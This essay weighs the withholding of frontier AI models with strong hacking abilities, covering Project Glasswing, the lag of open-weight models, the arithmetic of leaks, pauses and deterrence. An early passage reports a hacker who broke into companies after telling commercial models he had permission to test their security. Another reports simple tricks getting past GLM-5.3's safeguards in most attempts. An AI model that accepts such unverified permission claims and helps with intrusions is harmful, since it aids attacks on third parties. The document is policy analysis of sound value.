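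The assumption about the most dangerous 1% looks weaker now that AI can supply skills an attacker lacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He may have done little harm compared with what a state could do, but he might have managed much less without that help. Delay can protect people from attackers like him even if it does nothing to stop a state.

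He also didn't need any model's weights. He used models available to customers, told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security, and had ten requests flagged in more than 1,000 sessions. A developer that wants to withhold a dangerous ability therefore has to restrict who can use the model as well as keep the weights private.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser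 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

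Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

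The backlog grew after these early figures. In November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws were a little over 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

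In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 blocked work that could help either attackers or defenders, so Anthropic was still withholding most of the model's hacking ability.

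In August Anthropic found a way to share more of that ability. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a list of flaws or a suggested repair. The user cannot ask the model to write an attack. This reduces one of the main drawbacks of withholding, that defenders outside the chosen group get no help.

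Other developers soon caught up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought another in the same month. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues used simple tricks to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test.

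Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution was justified. GLM-5.3 may not have been quite as capable as Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3's hacking ability matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

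Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, or a little more if GLM-5.3 was weaker. Z.ai would have needed some of that time whatever Anthropic did. But if Anthropic had sold unrestricted access in April, attackers could have used Mythos Preview from the first day, so withholding the model did give defenders those months.

### How long a secret stays valuable

Even if a model never leaks, withholding it protects little once anyone can download an equally good one. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough limit on how long withholding can work.

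*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

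Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident.

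| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI's figures count against the idea that hacking ability spreads more slowly because companies withhold it. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months behind Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, even though Anthropic had released both to customers in the ordinary way. The lag was also shrinking, since AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.

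Most of these estimates start counting when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finishes a model three months before selling it, and open-weight models catch up three months after that, its lead is six months. For a self-improving system, the months before release could be the most important.

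People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Anyone with enough money can rent those chips, but a hobbyist has to wait for an equally good smaller model, which took up to a year according to a 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

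A developer can stay three months ahead for years, even though each model stays secret for only three months. That lead is worth more when progress is faster. In the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, software improves by a factor of about 1.6 in the first three months and roughly 14 in the last three. If the lag stayed at three months, everyone else would have the same time to prepare for a much bigger change by the end.

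### How long defenders need

The software industry usually keeps a newly found flaw secret for 90 days so that the software's maker can write a fix and users can install it. Withholding a model for three months is therefore just about long enough for a flaw found on the first day, but too short for one found later. For flaws found by the organisations that joined Glasswing in early June, the 90 days would have ended around the start of September at the earliest, after GLM-5.3 had come out.

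Writing the repair is a small part of protecting users from a flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average once somebody worked on them. Before that, a person has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it, and afterwards millions of users may have to install an update. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its article *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

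The period between writing a repair and delivering it has become more dangerous because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack the current version of Firefox by using repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It needed less than two days, while Mozilla sends out Firefox updates every week. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed. One remedy they suggest is to keep repairs private until they are ready to go out, a form of withholding that has to last only a few days.

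Extra months of secrecy help only if maintainers can use them to fix flaws. Anthropic projected, from the share of flaws that reviewers confirmed, that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. If maintainers could together fix 100 a month, to take an invented rate, they would need more than three years, and four extra months would barely matter. At 1,000 a month, four months would be enough. A developer facing the slower rate should probably spend more on repairs and less on prolonging secrecy. Anthropic moved in this direction in August by offering $35 million in credits for using its models to secure open-source software.

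A model that can drive its own improvement poses a harder problem, because nobody can list the flaws to repair before its release. The developer could use the delay to make the system safer, strengthen security or negotiate with rivals, but it is unclear how anyone would know when this work was finished. By then, the developer would also have a better model to withhold. A delay meant to last a few months could easily become permanent secrecy.

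### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that three developers hold equivalent models and each has a 5% chance of a leak every year, independently of the others. The chance that all three keep the secret for a year is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. Over five years, it is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

| Holders, each with a 5% yearly risk | Leak within three months | Within one year | Within five years |
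|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 4% | 14% | 54% |
| 6 | 7% | 26% | 79% |

A model is unlikely to stay secret permanently, even with fairly careful holders. Halving each holder's risk of a leak from 5% to 2.5% a year still leaves a 32% chance of a leak over five years with three holders. But if an equivalent open-weight model will appear in three months, only a leak before then matters, and the chance of that is about 4% even at the higher risk. Such a leak would come halfway through that period on average, so the expected loss is less than two days of a 93-day delay.

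That average is reassuring only if lost time is the worst result of an early leak. If the thief could use the model to do something irreversible, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, a 4% chance could still be far too high.

The yearly risk of 5% may also be far too low for a model that a major power badly wants, because the leading companies' security was below the level meant to stop such a power. If each holder's yearly risk were 50%, the chance of at least one leak within three months would be about 41%. The risks are also not independent. All three developers might use the same vulnerable software, for example, or hire the same contractor. If the three models always leaked together, the chance of a leak over five years at the 5% yearly risk would fall from 54% to 23%, but any leak would involve all three.

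### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want developers to keep dangerous models closed and to improve security quickly. The best argument for keeping a model closed is that it can still be released later or withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). No government could have done the same with an open-weight model.

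Closed models also gave governments some room to act when AI companies made discoveries that threatened encryption. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that some future discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models lack a large lead. With no lead, attackers could make the same discoveries at the same time as the people who have to replace the encryption.

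However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Researchers who can only send requests to a model may notice that it behaves badly without being able to learn why, which is EleutherAI's point about looking inside a model. A company that keeps its best model for internal use could also misjudge how dangerous the model is, and few people would be able to notice.

A developer can reduce this problem without publishing the weights. AISI tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Both depended on Anthropic's cooperation, so a legal right of access for independent testers would answer the objection better than voluntary invitations. But every tester who receives the weights or the methods is another possible source of a leak, so the number of such testers would have to stay small.

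### Releasing openly

Some people fear a leak less than they fear one company or government having the only system that can improve itself, because nobody else may be able to check what that holder does with its power. Giving everyone the model looks like a way to prevent this. In a report, Mozilla compares the situation to the early web, where it says an open community stopped one company from controlling access. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

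In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what developers are open about. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thought it plausible that openness about safety methods and a project's goals would also help in the long term. But sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could bring competitors closer together just before advanced AI arrives. In a race that close, a project might be unable to win if it used any safety method that delayed it or limited performance.

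He added that the judgement may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today have a lot to lose if the benefits of AI arrive too late for them, but a delay of a few years matters little to all future generations compared with a catastrophe.

Open weights also distribute power less widely than their supporters hope, because the owners of the largest data centres would still improve the model fastest. Developers also have things that they don't release with the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Publishing the weights of a self-improving system would let many people use it, including people who want to do harm, but only a few could compete in improving it.

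Supporters of open release can answer that one holder's dominance might be just as irreversible as a leak, and that weaker competitors still provide some check on a leader even if they never catch up. This is a stronger argument for publishing models slightly behind the best one than for publishing the best one itself, because the older models already give researchers and smaller companies most of the benefits.

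Uren, who supports neither side, thinks dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors for long. He wants governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing their own systems and those of private companies. He is probably right about the long term. But securing those systems takes time, so it helps to keep the best model from attackers for a few months while that work is done.

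### Slowing down before the threshold

A developer that stops before the threshold has no self-improving model to protect from theft. This is the main advantage of slowing down over withholding a finished model.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead.

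The hard part of a pause is verifying it. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. Anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Countries have found ways to verify arms treaties, but Anthropic says the methods and the trust took decades to develop. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 are an attempt to specify what starts one, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is a small step it could take alone.

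Unlike withholding, a pause also leaves defenders without the new model. If Anthropic had stopped before Mythos Preview, its partners would not have found those 10,000 flaws in the spring, and Z.ai might still have released GLM-5.3 in August. Supporters of a pause can reply that this is a weakness of one company pausing alone. If Z.ai had stopped too, attackers would not have had GLM-5.3.

A pause also makes security more important. Rivals who have agreed not to train better models can still gain by stealing one, and a country that wanted to cheat could start from a stolen copy of the best existing model.

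### Deterring rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose deterrence. They argue that if one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, move on to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also calls for states to keep model weights and advanced chips away from terrorists, so its strategy includes withholding.

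Deterrence has an advantage over secrecy because it could still work after a leak. A state that steals a model needs enormous data centres to start its own intelligence explosion, and other states can find and threaten them. This threat does little to deter a small group that runs a stolen model on a few rented servers, so the strategy also needs controls on weights and chips.

The most serious objection is that states would have to know when to act. If AI approaches the threshold gradually, no single event marks the point at which a rival's project becomes intolerable. Developers also keep much of the relevant evidence secret, such as how much research their unreleased models do. A state that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late to attack. Sabotage may also fail, as it largely does in *AI 2027*.

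Defenders of the strategy can reply that states could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack and by letting one another see more of their projects. These steps require some of the same verification as a pause, but rivals would not have to agree to stop.

Deterrence also complicates the case for better security. A rival that can steal the leader's model can stay in the race without attacking anything. If the leader makes theft impossible, the rival may decide that sabotage is its only option.
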